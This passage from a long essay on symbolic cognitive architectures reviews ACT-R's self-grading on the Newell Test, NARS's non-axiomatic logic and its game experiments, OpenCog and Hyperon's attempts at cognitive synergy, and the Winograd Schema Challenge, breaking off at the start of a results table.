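Anderson and Lebiere acknowledged that ACT-R was far from a complete theory of the mind. In their 2003 Newell Test, they turned Newell's requirements into twelve criteria and suggested a way to judge each one. For example, they proposed judging vast knowledge by how the size of the knowledge base affects performance, and language by whether the system is ready to take a test such as reading a passage and answering questions about it. They then graded ACT-R on a scale from "worst" to "best", along with classical connectionism, the neural network models of the mind that psychologists developed in the 1980s and 1990s.

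| Criterion | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge base | Worse | Mixed |
| Coping with a changing world | Mixed | Better |
| Combining different kinds of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Worse | Worse |
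| Learning | Better | Better |
| Development from childhood | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Fit with the brain | Best | Worse |

ACT-R's developers graded their own theory and gave it lower marks on several criteria that matter for general competence, including language and vast knowledge. Anderson and Lebiere thought this was largely because nobody had yet worked on those criteria intensively enough. The drone pilot was a serious attempt to do that work for language, but its builders ran into the limits of ACT-R's memory.

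Critics replied that the list of criteria was incomplete. *Real-world behavior as a constraint on the cognitive architecture* (2004) argues that an architecture must also be self-contained, and that both ACT-R and connectionism fail this requirement. ACT-R has difficulty meeting it because so much of each model comes from the modeller. In *What about embodiment?*, Spurrett wanted a criterion for how thinking depends on having a body. He argued that neither approach did particularly well on embodiment, whether or not the criterion about a changing world already covered it.

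Another objection was that the test rewards theories for what they can do, when a good theory should also rule things out. A programming system flexible enough to carry out any computation can imitate any behaviour, including behaviour that no human shows. On this view, to get credit for flexibility, a theory should predict which tasks people can do straight after hearing the instructions and which they have to practise first. It isn't enough that someone can write a model of each task. ACT-R's fixed timing and memory equations rule some things out, but a modeller who chooses the rules after seeing the data has a lot of freedom.

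### ACT-R as a theory of human performance

ACT-R has lasted well as a tool for explaining how people perform tasks. Researchers have used its models in more than 700 scientific publications, on subjects such as memory for lists, algebra, driving and using computer menus. They have also used it to predict activity in specific areas of the brain. Cognitive Tutor, a mathematics program used in thousands of American schools, grew out of the same work. It compares a student's steps with those of a model and uses the differences to determine what help the student needs. A separate model for each topic is acceptable in a tutor because a school knows in advance what it will teach.

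Researchers still study the fan effect. *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity* (2026) brings together fan experiments and distributional models, which derive the meanings of words from how people use them in text. Other researchers have adapted ACT-R to take its association strengths from language models, because entering them by hand is slow and unreliable for a large vocabulary. Another project replaces ACT-R's store of facts with vectors, long lists of numbers in which similar facts have similar values, partly so that memory can grow larger. A model can then store the contents of long documents without anyone entering each fact, but a person can no longer read a stored fact directly from its numbers.

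## Reasoning with too little time and evidence: NARS

ACT-R's memory and speed are limited to match people's. Pei Wang believes every intelligent system faces such limits, whatever it is made of, and designed NARS around them. *NAL Specification*, which sets out the system's logic, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources.

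In *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, Wang (2012) draws three requirements from this. The system must work with fixed processing power and storage. It must handle problems that can arrive at any moment and whose solutions may lose value while it computes them. It must also accept any information or question its language can express, so its builders cannot check in advance that the facts will be consistent or sufficient.

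### Evidence in place of axioms

Classical logic starts from axioms, which the reasoner takes as true and never revises. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026), a paper on how NARS handles goals, describes an idealised version of Wang's logic that works this way. In that version, a finite set of statements and everything that follows from them are true, and everything else is false. NARS itself treats each statement as a belief that new evidence can change, and it has no belief about anything for which it has no evidence. Cyc's rule for mice and moose, by contrast, treats a missing link as proof.

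Most simple beliefs in NARS are statements that one thing is a kind of another, such as "ravens are birds". *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a programming language for NARS agents, lists nine levels of the logic, which start with these statements and extend to time, goals and self-monitoring.

Each belief carries two numbers, frequency (*f*) and confidence (*c*):

`f = w⁺ / w`
`c = w / (w + k)`

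Here *w* is the total amount of evidence, *w⁺* is the part that supports the belief, and *k* is a constant, usually 1. Someone who has seen nine ravens, all black, believes "ravens are black" with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. If the tenth raven is white, the frequency falls to 0.9, but the confidence rises slightly, to 0.91, because there is now more evidence. Confidence never reaches 1, so any belief can be revised.

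Confidence is therefore not the probability that a belief is true. It measures how stable the frequency is likely to be when more evidence arrives. A coin that lands heads 5 times in 10 has the same frequency as one that lands heads 50 times in 100, but the confidences are 0.91 and 0.99. When NARS has to choose between beliefs, it combines the two numbers into an expectation:

`expectation = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5`

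An action that worked the only time the system tried it has an expectation of 0.75. One that worked 18 times out of 20 has an expectation of 0.88, so NARS ranks the second action higher despite its two failures.

Wang's formulas need no prior probabilities (estimates made before any evidence arrives), so the builders don't have to invent numbers, the problem that led Cyc's team to give up numerical certainties. However, *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024), which compares NARS with a probabilistic logic, notes that NARS also lacks figures for how common each category is, which makes statistical induction difficult.

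### A chain of ten premises

If ravens are birds and birds are animals, then ravens are animals. For this kind of deduction, Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, gives these formulas:

`f = f₁ × f₂`
`c = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂`

If a chain has ten premises, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, the conclusion still has frequency 1 because there is no evidence against it, but its confidence is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That confidence is equivalent to about 0.54 observations, although each premise is based on nine. If the premises also have a frequency of 0.9, confidence falls much faster, to about 0.001 when the system adds them one at a time.

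The way to recover confidence is revision, which adds up separate bodies of evidence for the same statement:

`w⁺ = w₁⁺ + w₂⁺`
`w = w₁ + w₂`

Suppose the system reaches the same conclusion through several chains like the first, all with frequency 1 throughout and no evidence in common.

| Independent ten-premise chains | Total evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.52 |
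| 5 | 2.68 | 0.73 |
| 17 | 9.10 | 0.90 |

It takes 17 chains to make the conclusion as secure as any one of the premises. A single direct observation raises confidence more than a second chain would, from 0.35 to 0.61. If the observation contradicts the conclusion, confidence still rises to 0.61, but frequency drops from 1 to 0.35.

Revision is valid only if the bodies of evidence are separate. If two chains of reasoning start from the same mistaken report, revision would count that report twice. But NARS can tolerate conflicting evidence about a statement, whereas in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

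These rules make NARS discount long arguments much more heavily than Cyc does. A conclusion that depends on a chain of a hundred premises, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, has a confidence of only about 0.00003. This is sensible for everyday generalisations, but NARS can conclude little from a long chain unless every premise is nearly certain.

### What to think about next

The formulas give the strength of a conclusion but do not determine which conclusions to draw. OpenNARS, the main open-source version, groups beliefs by concept, so its beliefs about ravens are stored together. It keeps the concepts in a store called a bag and gives each one a priority. To make an inference, it picks a concept, a task (such as a question or a new piece of information) and a belief. The choice is partly random, but items with higher priority are more likely to be picked.

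OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), which Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse designed for practical use, has a stricter method. All new information and conclusions enter a fixed-size queue, and ONA takes items from it in order of priority. Higher-priority items displace most of the others before their turn. ONA also keeps only a limited number of learned rules for reaching each outcome and discards those with the lowest expectation.

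NARS avoids the search explosion that defeated Cyc's general theorem prover by never trying to follow every path. Its memory and the work it does per step have fixed limits, and when someone needs an answer, it gives the best one it has found so far. But there are still as many possible paths, and NARS may try only a few of them, so it may miss the answer where an exhaustive search would take too long.

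Dropping items makes this more likely. NARS may have to work out a dropped conclusion again, and it may have no way to recover a dropped fact. Suppose it once learned that Beth is Ann's daughter, but dropped this fact because nothing had used it for months. When Beth takes her first step, NARS cannot conclude that Ann is smiling, even though the missing fact took up hardly any memory.

ONA therefore depends heavily on its priority rules, and a reasonable rule can have unwelcome effects. When ONA cannot reach a goal in one action, it works backwards and creates subgoals. It calculates a subgoal's priority by multiplying the expectation that the subgoal is worth achieving by the priority of the goal above it. If the goal and all the rules involved have frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, the priority is about 0.9 one step back from the goal, 0.39 five steps back and 0.06 ten steps back. This keeps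 ONA from straying far from its goals, but it also means that almost anything closer to a goal can displace the first step of a long plan, including subgoals that turn out to be useless.

Researchers disagree about how much people have to adjust such settings. Hammer ran ONA in three different games with its default settings, changing only its rate of random actions to match a rival program's. However, a talk at Temple University's *NARS Workshop* (2025) proposed using evolutionary algorithms to free designers from "manually tweaking meta-level parameters for each specific problem domain and experiment". If such tweaking is the usual practice, part of the system's judgement about what matters comes from its designers.

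### Games with three inputs

Hammer compared ONA with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates of the reward from each action in each situation. ONA instead records which events follow its actions. When it shoots at an aligned enemy and hits, it forms the rule "if the enemy is aligned and I shoot, I hit". One such experience gives the rule a confidence of at most 0.5, and repeated experiences add evidence through revision.

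Each program played each game ten times, for 10,000 steps. Scores in the first three rows are the share of shots or returns that succeeded, and the score in the last row is the number of food items collected.

| Task | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong, with a "stop" action | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong, without it | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot finding food in a grid | 91 | 87 |

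The one clear difference comes from how the bat moves in this version of Pong. "Left" keeps it moving until another action changes its course, so what happens next depends on earlier actions that the Q-learner's table does not record. ONA learned to use "stop" in seven of the ten runs, and the Q-learner in none.

Hammer helped build ONA, and the tasks were tiny. In Space Invaders, the programs received only the enemy's relative position (left, right or aligned), not the screen image, and chose among four actions. A table with 12 entries, one for each combination of position and action, covers that game completely.

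*Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (Beikmohammadi and Magnússon, 2023) compared ONA with Q-learning on seven harder tasks, with ten runs of 100,000 steps each. ONA did better on four versions of FrozenLake, in which the player must cross a grid of 16 or 64 squares without falling into a hole. In two versions, the ice is slippery and the player moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time. Q-learning did better at walking along a cliff, driving a taxi and playing Flappy Bird, in which a bird must fly through gaps between pipes.

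Each system had a disadvantage in the comparison. ONA was notified only when it had finished a task, while the Q-learner received all the rewards along the way. In Flappy Bird, the Q-learner beat ONA despite having less information. Its input was the sum of the absolute values of two distances, which did not show whether the next gap was above or below the bird.

### When the controls change

Adapting to change is closer to what Wang means by intelligence. In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (2021), Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues had ONA and four reinforcement learners balance a pole on a moving cart. Once a learner had mastered this, the researchers swapped the left and right controls, and later swapped them back. All five did far worse after the first swap.

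According to the paper's abstract, only NARS performed about as well after the controls returned to normal as it had at first. But according to its discussion, the Q-learner and a neural-network version of it improved with every swap, reaching the target sooner each time. These statements may rest on different measures, but the result is still weak evidence that NARS alone retains what it has learned. Eberding and colleagues also ran ONA only five times, compared with 30 for most of the other systems.

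ONA cannot use raw numbers, so the researchers again had to prepare its input. They divided each of the four measurements, such as the angle of the pole, into four ranges, which left 256 possible situations. Practical systems also process the input before NARS reasons about it. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022) gives NARS the type, location, speed and direction of vehicles, which NARS combines with its background knowledge to produce warnings.

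### Tests in 2025 and 2026

In *Arbitrarily Applicable Same/Opposite Relational Responding with NARS*, Johansson, Hammer and Lofthouse (2025) gave NARS a task borrowed from psychology. NARS saw a symbol and the cue "same" or "opposite", then picked one of two other symbols. It learned, for instance, that B2 and C2 are both opposites of A1. The researchers then tested whether it would treat B2 and C2 as the same, which it had not been taught. NARS chose correctly every time on such untrained pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

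The system learned general patterns, such as "if *x* is the same as *y* and *y* is the opposite of *z*, then *x* is the opposite of *z*", and applied them to new symbols. But Johansson and colleagues had first extended NARS with a mechanism for learning relations and trained the system on those patterns with other symbols. They call the structures relatively simple and leave open whether the method scales.

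In April 2026, *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) presented a larger collection of 1,000 short reasoning problems in English, each with a translation into the language of NARS. In one, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and the question is whether Jasiah is not innovative. The correct answer is "uncertain", because nothing connects these facts to being innovative. The 300 hardest problems take six to nine steps.

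These problems cannot show how often NARS succeeds, because Gabriel and Wang kept only those that ONA had already answered correctly. Even the correct answers need careful interpretation. ONA ran for 20 reasoning cycles before each question, and the researchers counted a missing answer as "uncertain", so on a problem like Jasiah's, a system that had run out of time would get the same mark as one that had processed the evidence. For "true" and "false", they looked only at frequency, so a conclusion with a confidence of 0.35 counted as much as one with 0.99.

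The theory is also still changing. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* identifies a paradox in how NARS reasons about goals and proposes extending the logic to deal with it.

### Skills and the ability to learn them

Wang argues that NARS should not be judged by how well it solves problems, the common standard in AI, because the project aims at a general ability to learn skills from experience. Conventional software can be very capable, but its capability comes from its design. By this reasoning, a benchmark score measures skills rather than intelligence, so Wang would not judge NARS by a low score on a practical task.

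The distinction is fair, and it applies well to a program whose developers supplied all its knowledge. But Wang's criticism of the mainstream was stronger in 2012, when most AI programs still did one job each. The argument also doesn't exempt NARS from testing, because researchers can measure how many skills a system learns and how much experience each one takes, even though the field has few shared tests for doing so.

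The experiments so far each measure learning on one small task. None ran a single copy of NARS on Pong, then the taxi task, then the logic problems to see whether earlier learning helped. Nor did any test whether the priority rules still pick out the few beliefs that matter when NARS's memory holds millions, as Cyc's does.

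## Combining many methods in one system: OpenCog and Hyperon

OpenCog's builders hope that several very different methods will make up for one another's weaknesses, whereas NARS uses one logic for everything. Pei Wang worked on OpenCog's predecessor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, which was meant to combine NARS-style reasoning with probabilistic logic, evolutionary learning and other techniques. Ben Goertzel's group later released large parts of Novamente's code as OpenCog.

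Goertzel did not want to repeat Cyc's reliance on hand-entered knowledge. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), he recalls that entering all the necessary knowledge by hand already seemed "absurd" by the early 1980s. OpenCog would instead gain knowledge through its own learning and from human teaching, though people would still design the learning methods and the format in which those methods store their results.

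### One graph for every method

OpenCog keeps its knowledge in the AtomSpace, a network of nodes and links that the developers call Atoms. A node can stand for a person or a concept. A link can join any number of nodes and other links. For instance, "Anna and Bob are friends" is one link, and "Carl doubts that Anna and Bob are friends" is another that connects Carl to the first. Atoms also carry numbers, such as a statement's probability and current importance.

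Four of the main methods that work on this graph are:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which draws uncertain conclusions from stored statements and gives each one a strength and a confidence.
- MOSES, which evolves small programs. It starts from a simple program, tries variations and keeps the ones that do best.
- The pattern miner, which searches the graph for combinations of Atoms that occur surprisingly often.
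- Economic attention allocation (ECAN), which does the job that priorities do in NARS. It treats importance as a currency, so Atoms earn wages for being useful and pay rent for staying in the attentional focus, the small set of Atoms that serves as working memory.

Cyc's reasoners also pass problems to one another, but many do only one narrow calculation. OpenCog has fewer methods, and each is meant to be useful in almost any field.

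### How two methods answer one question

Suppose a user asks how likely Bob is to have cancer. The AtomSpace contains the facts that Anna smokes and that Anna and Bob are friends, the general rules that friends tend to have the same smoking habits and that smoking leads to cancer, and thousands of facts about other people. PLN and ECAN could work on the question together like this:

1. PLN needs a fact to start from. It draws a few Atoms at random and takes the one with the highest short-term importance, here "Anna smokes".
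2. It combines this with the friendship, concludes that Bob probably smokes, and adds the conclusion to the graph.
3. The system compares the conclusion with what it would expect of an average person. Bob is much more likely to smoke than average, so the conclusion counts as surprising and gains importance.
4. ECAN passes some of that importance on to connected Atoms, including the rule about smoking and cancer.
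5. PLN is now more likely to pick these Atoms next. It applies the rule to Bob and estimates his risk.

PLN alone could start from any fact about anyone, so it would face the same search explosion that made Cyc's general theorem prover fail. ECAN steers PLN towards facts connected with earlier discoveries, and PLN's new discoveries give ECAN more information about what matters.

### The hypothesis of cognitive synergy

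Goertzel calls this kind of mutual help cognitive synergy and considers it a possible general principle of intelligence. In his account, every method eventually faces more possibilities than it can search, but different methods get stuck on different problems. A stuck method can translate its unfinished work into another method's terms so that the other method can help.

*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) defines this more exactly. A method is stuck when it can find no step that would, with high probability and confidence, bring the system much closer to its goals. Two methods have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. Suppose each method gets stuck on 40 of 100 problems. If both get stuck on the same 40, neither can help the other. If their failures are unrelated, both get stuck on only about 16, and they could solve the other 84 with a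 perfect exchange between them.

The exchange also has to be cheap enough. In Goertzel's example, a system already believes that Bob is nice and needs to reach the conclusion that Bob is helpful. Logic might get there on its own, or it might hand the problem to evolutionary learning and translate the answer back. Goertzel conjectures that where there is synergy, the detour will often take much less computation:

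`cost(translate) + cost(evolutionary learning) + cost(translate back) ≪ cost(logic alone)`

Researchers could test both conditions by running each method alone and then the combination, on the same varied problems and with the same total computing time. The hypothesis would gain support if the combination solved many problems that no method solved alone, and lose support if the methods failed on the same problems or if translation took more computation than it saved.

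Goertzel also conjectures that the methods must be similar enough to translate each other's intermediate results, but different enough to fail in different places. If so, designers can't assume that two useful algorithms will work well together, because the pair may be too similar or too different. Goertzel calls his own arguments about OpenCog's components "hand-wavy" and notes, for example, that nobody had yet systematically studied the supposed synergy between two of OpenCog's ways of forming new concepts.

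### Smokers, friends and noise

Two published experiments tested whether ECAN helps PLN. The first, *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues, 2014), used two standard problems from work on Markov logic, another way to combine logic with probability. One was a very small problem about smokers and their friends, including Edward and Bob. PLN estimated Edward's chance of cancer at 62 per cent and Bob's at 45 per cent, while Markov logic estimated 75 and 50 per cent.

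The other problem was to sort research papers into categories using their authors and citations. Human raters agree on 72 per cent of the papers, and simple statistical methods get up to 66 per cent right. Harrigan and colleagues gave no score for PLN. They found that adding ECAN helped little on either problem, but predicted that it would help if the system had to find the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones.

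Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*, tested that prediction by adding invented people to the smokers problem as noise. Each invented smoker came with five associates, so adding 20 smokers also added 100 associates. In every cycle, PLN took five reasoning steps and ECAN then updated the importance of the Atoms. With ECAN, the number of cycles needed to reach the right conclusions stayed in roughly the same range as the researchers added more people, although the averages over 100 runs were somewhat erratic. Without ECAN, PLN failed to find the conclusions once there was appreciable noise.

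This test directly compared a combination with one of its parts, and the combination did clearly better. The researchers had also said in advance what kind of problem would show the benefit. But they built the problem for that purpose and called it a toy. They compared the combination with PLN choosing its premises unguided, not with a simpler filter or with reasoning backwards from the question, which had solved the original problem in 2014. The test therefore shows that ECAN can usefully guide a logic program in one small case, but it is little evidence of whether four or eight methods together would reach broad competence.

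### Dogs, robots and genes

Most of OpenCog's other demonstrations were applications. Its GitHub page lists a virtual dog that plays fetch, robots made with Hanson Robotics, financial and genomic systems, and a program that predicts risk from clinicians' notes. The list gives no sizes or success rates. The variety suggests that the AtomSpace was flexible, but people selected and combined the components for each application.

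OpenCog could also play a modest part in a system. In 2023, the dialogue system of Grace, a humanoid elder-care robot, combined language models, specially trained neural networks and OpenCog. Goertzel and colleagues write that OpenCog handled "aspects of semantics and memory". Language models can converse without OpenCog, so a good conversation with Grace would be weak evidence for OpenCog's design.

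The biology work made more use of the combination. In *Speculative scientific inference via synergetic combination*, Goertzel, Geisweiller and colleagues applied MOSES and PLN to gene activity data. MOSES found patterns in the data, and PLN generalised them using an ontology, a structured catalogue of biological categories. For example, if MOSES finds that three genes distinguish two groups of patients, and the catalogue lists all three under DNA repair, PLN can suggest that other DNA repair genes matter too. This division of labour is sensible because MOSES has no background knowledge and PLN is poor at finding patterns in raw numbers. However, the work was a case study, so it could not show how often such suggestions are right.

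A later project in the same field studied flies that live five to eight times as long as ordinary ones. In 2023 the developers hoped to use PLN to work out which causes of the flies' long lives might apply to people. They chose logic because there was too little data for the usual machine learning methods.

### Why integration cost so much

With *n* methods, there are *n* × (*n* − 1) ways for one to help another. The plan for OpenCog has tables covering eight processes, including inference, attention, simulation and goal management, which makes 56 combinations. The tables describe useful help for 46 of them. For example, simulation can check a tentative conclusion from inference. The smokers experiment covered two of the 46, attention helping inference and inference helping attention. A ninth process would add 16 combinations, and the eight processes also form 56 groups of three that might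 behave differently from any pair.

A shared format removes part of this work. If eight programs each had their own format, their builders might need 56 translators. With a common graph, each program only has to read and write the graph's format. But the programs still affect each other through what they write, and the builders still have to understand those effects.

OpenCog's components also only partly shared the format. Goertzel wrote in 2017 that each one worked in its own way, "for a mix of fundamental and historical reasons", partly in the graph and partly in outside software. OpenCog still lists a version of MOSES that runs on the AtomSpace among its immature projects that have not taken off.

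Of all the methods, neural networks fitted the AtomSpace graph worst. They mostly multiply large arrays of numbers, which graphics processors do very fast, whereas a program working on the graph follows links from one item to the next. When Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected OpenCog to Torch, a deep learning library, the combination was inefficient because OpenCog was much slower than the neural software.

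Ordinary databases did not suit the AtomSpace well. OpenCog describes it as a database in RAM, a computer's fast working memory, so a very large graph needs storage elsewhere. Different kinds of database are good at different tasks, such as finding nodes by name or finding every link that points to a node, and the developers knew of none that offered all the indexes they needed. Databases also usually keep recently used items, or items stored close together, in fast memory. This works poorly for the AtomSpace, where the next item a program needs may be related in meaning to the last one but stored far from it and long unused.

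Tuning one component could disturb another, as happened in the smokers experiment. ECAN had placed every Atom above a fixed level of importance in the attentional focus. The focus sometimes grew so large that PLN slowed down and spent its time on noise, so the researchers limited it to 30 Atoms. They also changed how ECAN balances rent and wages, because its behaviour had become erratic. Another choice was how to turn surprise into importance. They took *d*, a measure of how far a conclusion differs from the average, and used

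`d × 10^d`

With this formula, a conclusion that differs by 0.5 gets about 12.6 times the score of one that differs by 0.1. The researchers had no theoretical reason for the formula and kept it because it seemed to work. All these settings suited PLN on one problem. If the pattern miner also took its Atoms from the focus, it would have to work with the same 30, even if that was too few to find a pattern.

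OpenCog's developers describe the main integration code, on its own page, as a laboratory with equipment "from well-polished to mostly-broken" and as "very far" from artificial general intelligence. They say one component, a model of psychological states, had become "a mashup of two unrelated ideas". By 2021 they had moved the most useful parts elsewhere, and some of the remaining code no longer compiles.

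OpenCog's overview lists PLN, the attention system (ECAN), the original MOSES and the Hanson robot software under "fossils", experiments that were "educational and fun, but turned out to be unworkable". Abandoning these main components suggests that the synergy between them did not work well in practice. The main surviving component, the AtomSpace, was still active and supported in 2025. The group around Goertzel, however, has been rebuilding PLN and ECAN on a new foundation.

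### Hyperon and the MeTTa language

That foundation is Hyperon, a rewrite of nearly all of OpenCog that several developers began to consider around 2020 because the old system was too hard to scale and to use. Goertzel admits that OpenCog had "pretty much failed" to attract a large community of programmers. He says this was because it was never easy to use, it had no simple and exciting demonstrations for newcomers, and general intelligence was an unpopular goal until recently.

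Hyperon keeps the AtomSpace and adds a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are themselves pieces of the graph. A very small one might look like this:

`(= (smokes Anna) True)`
`(= (at-risk $x) (smokes $x))`

The first line states a fact, and the second a rule in which `$x` can stand for anyone. To evaluate `(at-risk Anna)`, the interpreter searches the graph for a matching equation, replaces the expression with `(smokes Anna)`, searches again and gets `True`. If the query has a variable in place of Anna's name, the interpreter can find Anna as an answer. For Bob, it finds no equation for `(smokes Bob)`, so it leaves the expression as it is instead of returning `False`.

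Hyperon's developers want as much of the system as possible to be written in MeTTa. Rules written in MeTTa are Atoms, so other programs in the system can search them, reason about them and rewrite them, which they can't do with rules written in an ordinary language like Python. Writing the reasoning methods in MeTTa would also put them into the common format, which OpenCog never fully achieved.

MeTTa's design makes it easy to write programs that nobody else understands, because the language has only four basic kinds of object and lets programmers rename almost anything. When the developers gave the comma a special meaning in queries, they broke the code of someone who had used it to mark a pair. Queries can also be slow. If one query uses the results of another, the simplest implementation runs it once for each result, so a thousand results lead to a thousand more searches.

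Goertzel once thought AI researchers should resist the temptation to create new programming languages, because some had realized after 30 years that they had spent their careers on them. The defence of MeTTa is that the team had already built prototypes of the methods it wanted and knew what it needed from a language.

PLN's biggest problem is still choosing which reasoning steps to take. Hyperon is meant to record its reasoning on simple tasks, find sequences of steps that worked, and reuse them on harder tasks, which resembles Soar's chunking. Nil Geisweiller, PLN's lead developer, points out that this is difficult for the hardest proofs because a system has to succeed at least once before it can learn from its successes.

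### Performance goals and the state of Hyperon in 2026

Hyperon's developers want the graph to hold at least as much information as language models take in from their training text. The largest step they have reported is a prototype of the Distributed AtomSpace, which spreads the graph over several machines. It ran on five servers and held 300 million Atoms, about ten times the number of assertions in Cyc, though a single assertion usually takes several Atoms. Goertzel and colleagues call the response times for typical queries "encouraging" but give no figures. The prototype was not yet part of Hyperon, but they planned to release an alpha version with the distributed graph and the MeTTa interpreter around the end of March 2024.

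Since then, the developers have built MORK, an engine meant to run MeTTa programs much faster. In *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, they write that it could speed up important uses "by thousands to millions of times", and compare this to the difference between a crocodile's brain and a human's. This potential speedup is a design goal; a measurement would have to include a task, a machine and the time before and after. *About MORK (MORKL and MM2)*, a description on the project's forum, credits the engine with making large-scale computations practical but gives no figures.

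If a program has ten possible steps at every point, running it a million times faster would let it search only six steps deeper in the same time. Hyperon would therefore still need components like ECAN to guide its search well, and researchers have tested ECAN together with PLN mainly on small problems.

Neural networks have taken on a larger role in the design. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel describes a "neural space" that lets a MeTTa program query a language model the same way it queries the graph. PLN could also guide the model's retraining. In February 2026 Goertzel proposed HyperClaw, a layer that coordinates language models, symbolic reasoners and other systems. According to Video Highlight's *Hyperclaw*, a summary of Goertzel's video presentation, rules written in MeTTa determine which of these systems gets attention, from moment to moment and over longer periods. The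 summary describes HyperClaw's structure but reports no tests of it. In this design, the hand-built part no longer has to supply most of the knowledge or language skill, but it still has to decide when one method should hand over to another, which OpenCog's builders found so hard.

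## How learned systems took over perception, language and common sense

Goertzel's newest design leaves most language work to language models. Other builders had handed sight and hearing to learned systems long before, because rules and logical statements are poor at turning a camera image or a sound into a symbol. Learned systems took over common sense later, when language models passed a test that researchers had designed to require it.

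### Connecting the word "cup" to a cup

A household robot might have this rule:

*If the goal is to clear the table and there is a cup on the table, pick up the cup.*

The rule acts only when working memory contains a statement such as `on(Cup1, Table1)`. A camera instead supplies a list of numbers, 921,600 of them for a small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, and no fixed group of them means "cup". The numbers change whenever someone switches on a lamp, turns the cup or puts a kettle in front of it.

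More rules do not close this gap. A programmer could add that cups have handles, but the program would then have to recognise handles, and paper cups have none. This is an example of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a program's symbols come to stand for things in the world. Lenat and colleagues had hoped to give Cyc's labels meaning by linking them to general knowledge. Such links help a program reason about cups, but not find one in a picture.

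### Simplified inputs and attached modules

Many builders avoided the problem by giving their programs symbols from the start. In their survey of 84 architectures, Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that symbolic ones tended to take data directly, as their only input. Vision was the sense that architectures most often included, but more than half of them simulated it. A typical simulation gives the program a list of objects with their labels, colours and positions, so the program never has to recognise a cup in an image. The program in the NARS experiments similarly received an enemy's position as left, right or aligned.

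Other builders attached a separate module that turned images into labels. Soar has no perceptual system of its own for physical sensors, so the developers of Rosie, an agent built on Soar, added one. ADAPT, a robot architecture that used Soar for control, tracked a red ball rolling on a table. Builders often colour-coded objects in this way to make them easier to recognise. Many teams used off-the-shelf software for speech. Ymir had its own grammar-based recogniser, which could understand about 100 words.

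Most of the vision systems in the survey could recognise only a handful of object types. The one that could distinguish dozens, Leabra, was a network of simulated neurons. Kotseruba and Tsotsos were surprised that so few architectures used deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), given its success elsewhere.

An attached module does ground the word "cup", but it passes only a little information to the rules. If the module labels a cup as a bowl, the rules treat it as a bowl. The rest of the image might have revealed the mistake, but the rules can't use it unless someone builds a route back to the image.

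### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Common-sense reasoning looked like better ground for hand-built knowledge. In 2011 Hector Levesque, co-author of the 1985 paper on expressiveness and tractability, proposed a test of it, and he published a fuller version with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history. This is the best-known item:

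*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.*

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", a program has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "large". The test uses one sentence from each such pair, chosen at random, so a trick like "pick the nearest noun" works half the time. Levesque also ruled out sentences that word association could solve. He rejected one in which a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

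The test was named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair of sentences about councilmen and demonstrators. Lenat had used almost the same example in 1995 to defend writing common sense by hand, so the challenge tested an assumption behind Cyc, although Cycorp did not enter.

The only Winograd Schema Challenge competition took place in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the first round had 60 pronoun problems, taken mostly from books, such as "The donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did." A system needed 90 per cent to win. People could reach that score, since the 21 participants in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* gave the intended answer 91 per cent of the time on a larger pool of items.

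Four teams entered a total of six systems, which scored between 32 and 48 per cent. After the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input, two systems from one team, which used neural networks, rose to 58 per cent. Most of the other entrants had hand-coded only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and their programs did no better than chance on new ones. Nobody qualified for the second round, which would have used true Winograd schemas.

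The format may have lost the entrants some points. Artificial Detective's *Winograd Schema Challenge 2016 results* (2019), a blog post by one program's developer, complains that the rules changed shortly before the deadline and that the final sentences were unlike the official practice ones. But a program with broad common sense should cope with an unfamiliar kind of sentence.

As with the cup, the main difficulty was getting from the raw input to the right symbols, not logical reasoning. According to Kocijan and colleagues, a program that Sharma described in 2019 solved 84.2 per cent of the official items when people translated the sentences into its formal language and supplied the background knowledge. With an automatic translator, it solved fewer than 50 per cent.

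A language model does not need such a translation because it can calculate how probable any piece of text is. A researcher can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and take the more probable version as the answer. The table shows scores on the standard set of 273 sentences. People score about 92 per cent on a sample of them.

| Date | System | Extra training on pronoun problems | Score |
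|---|---|---|---|
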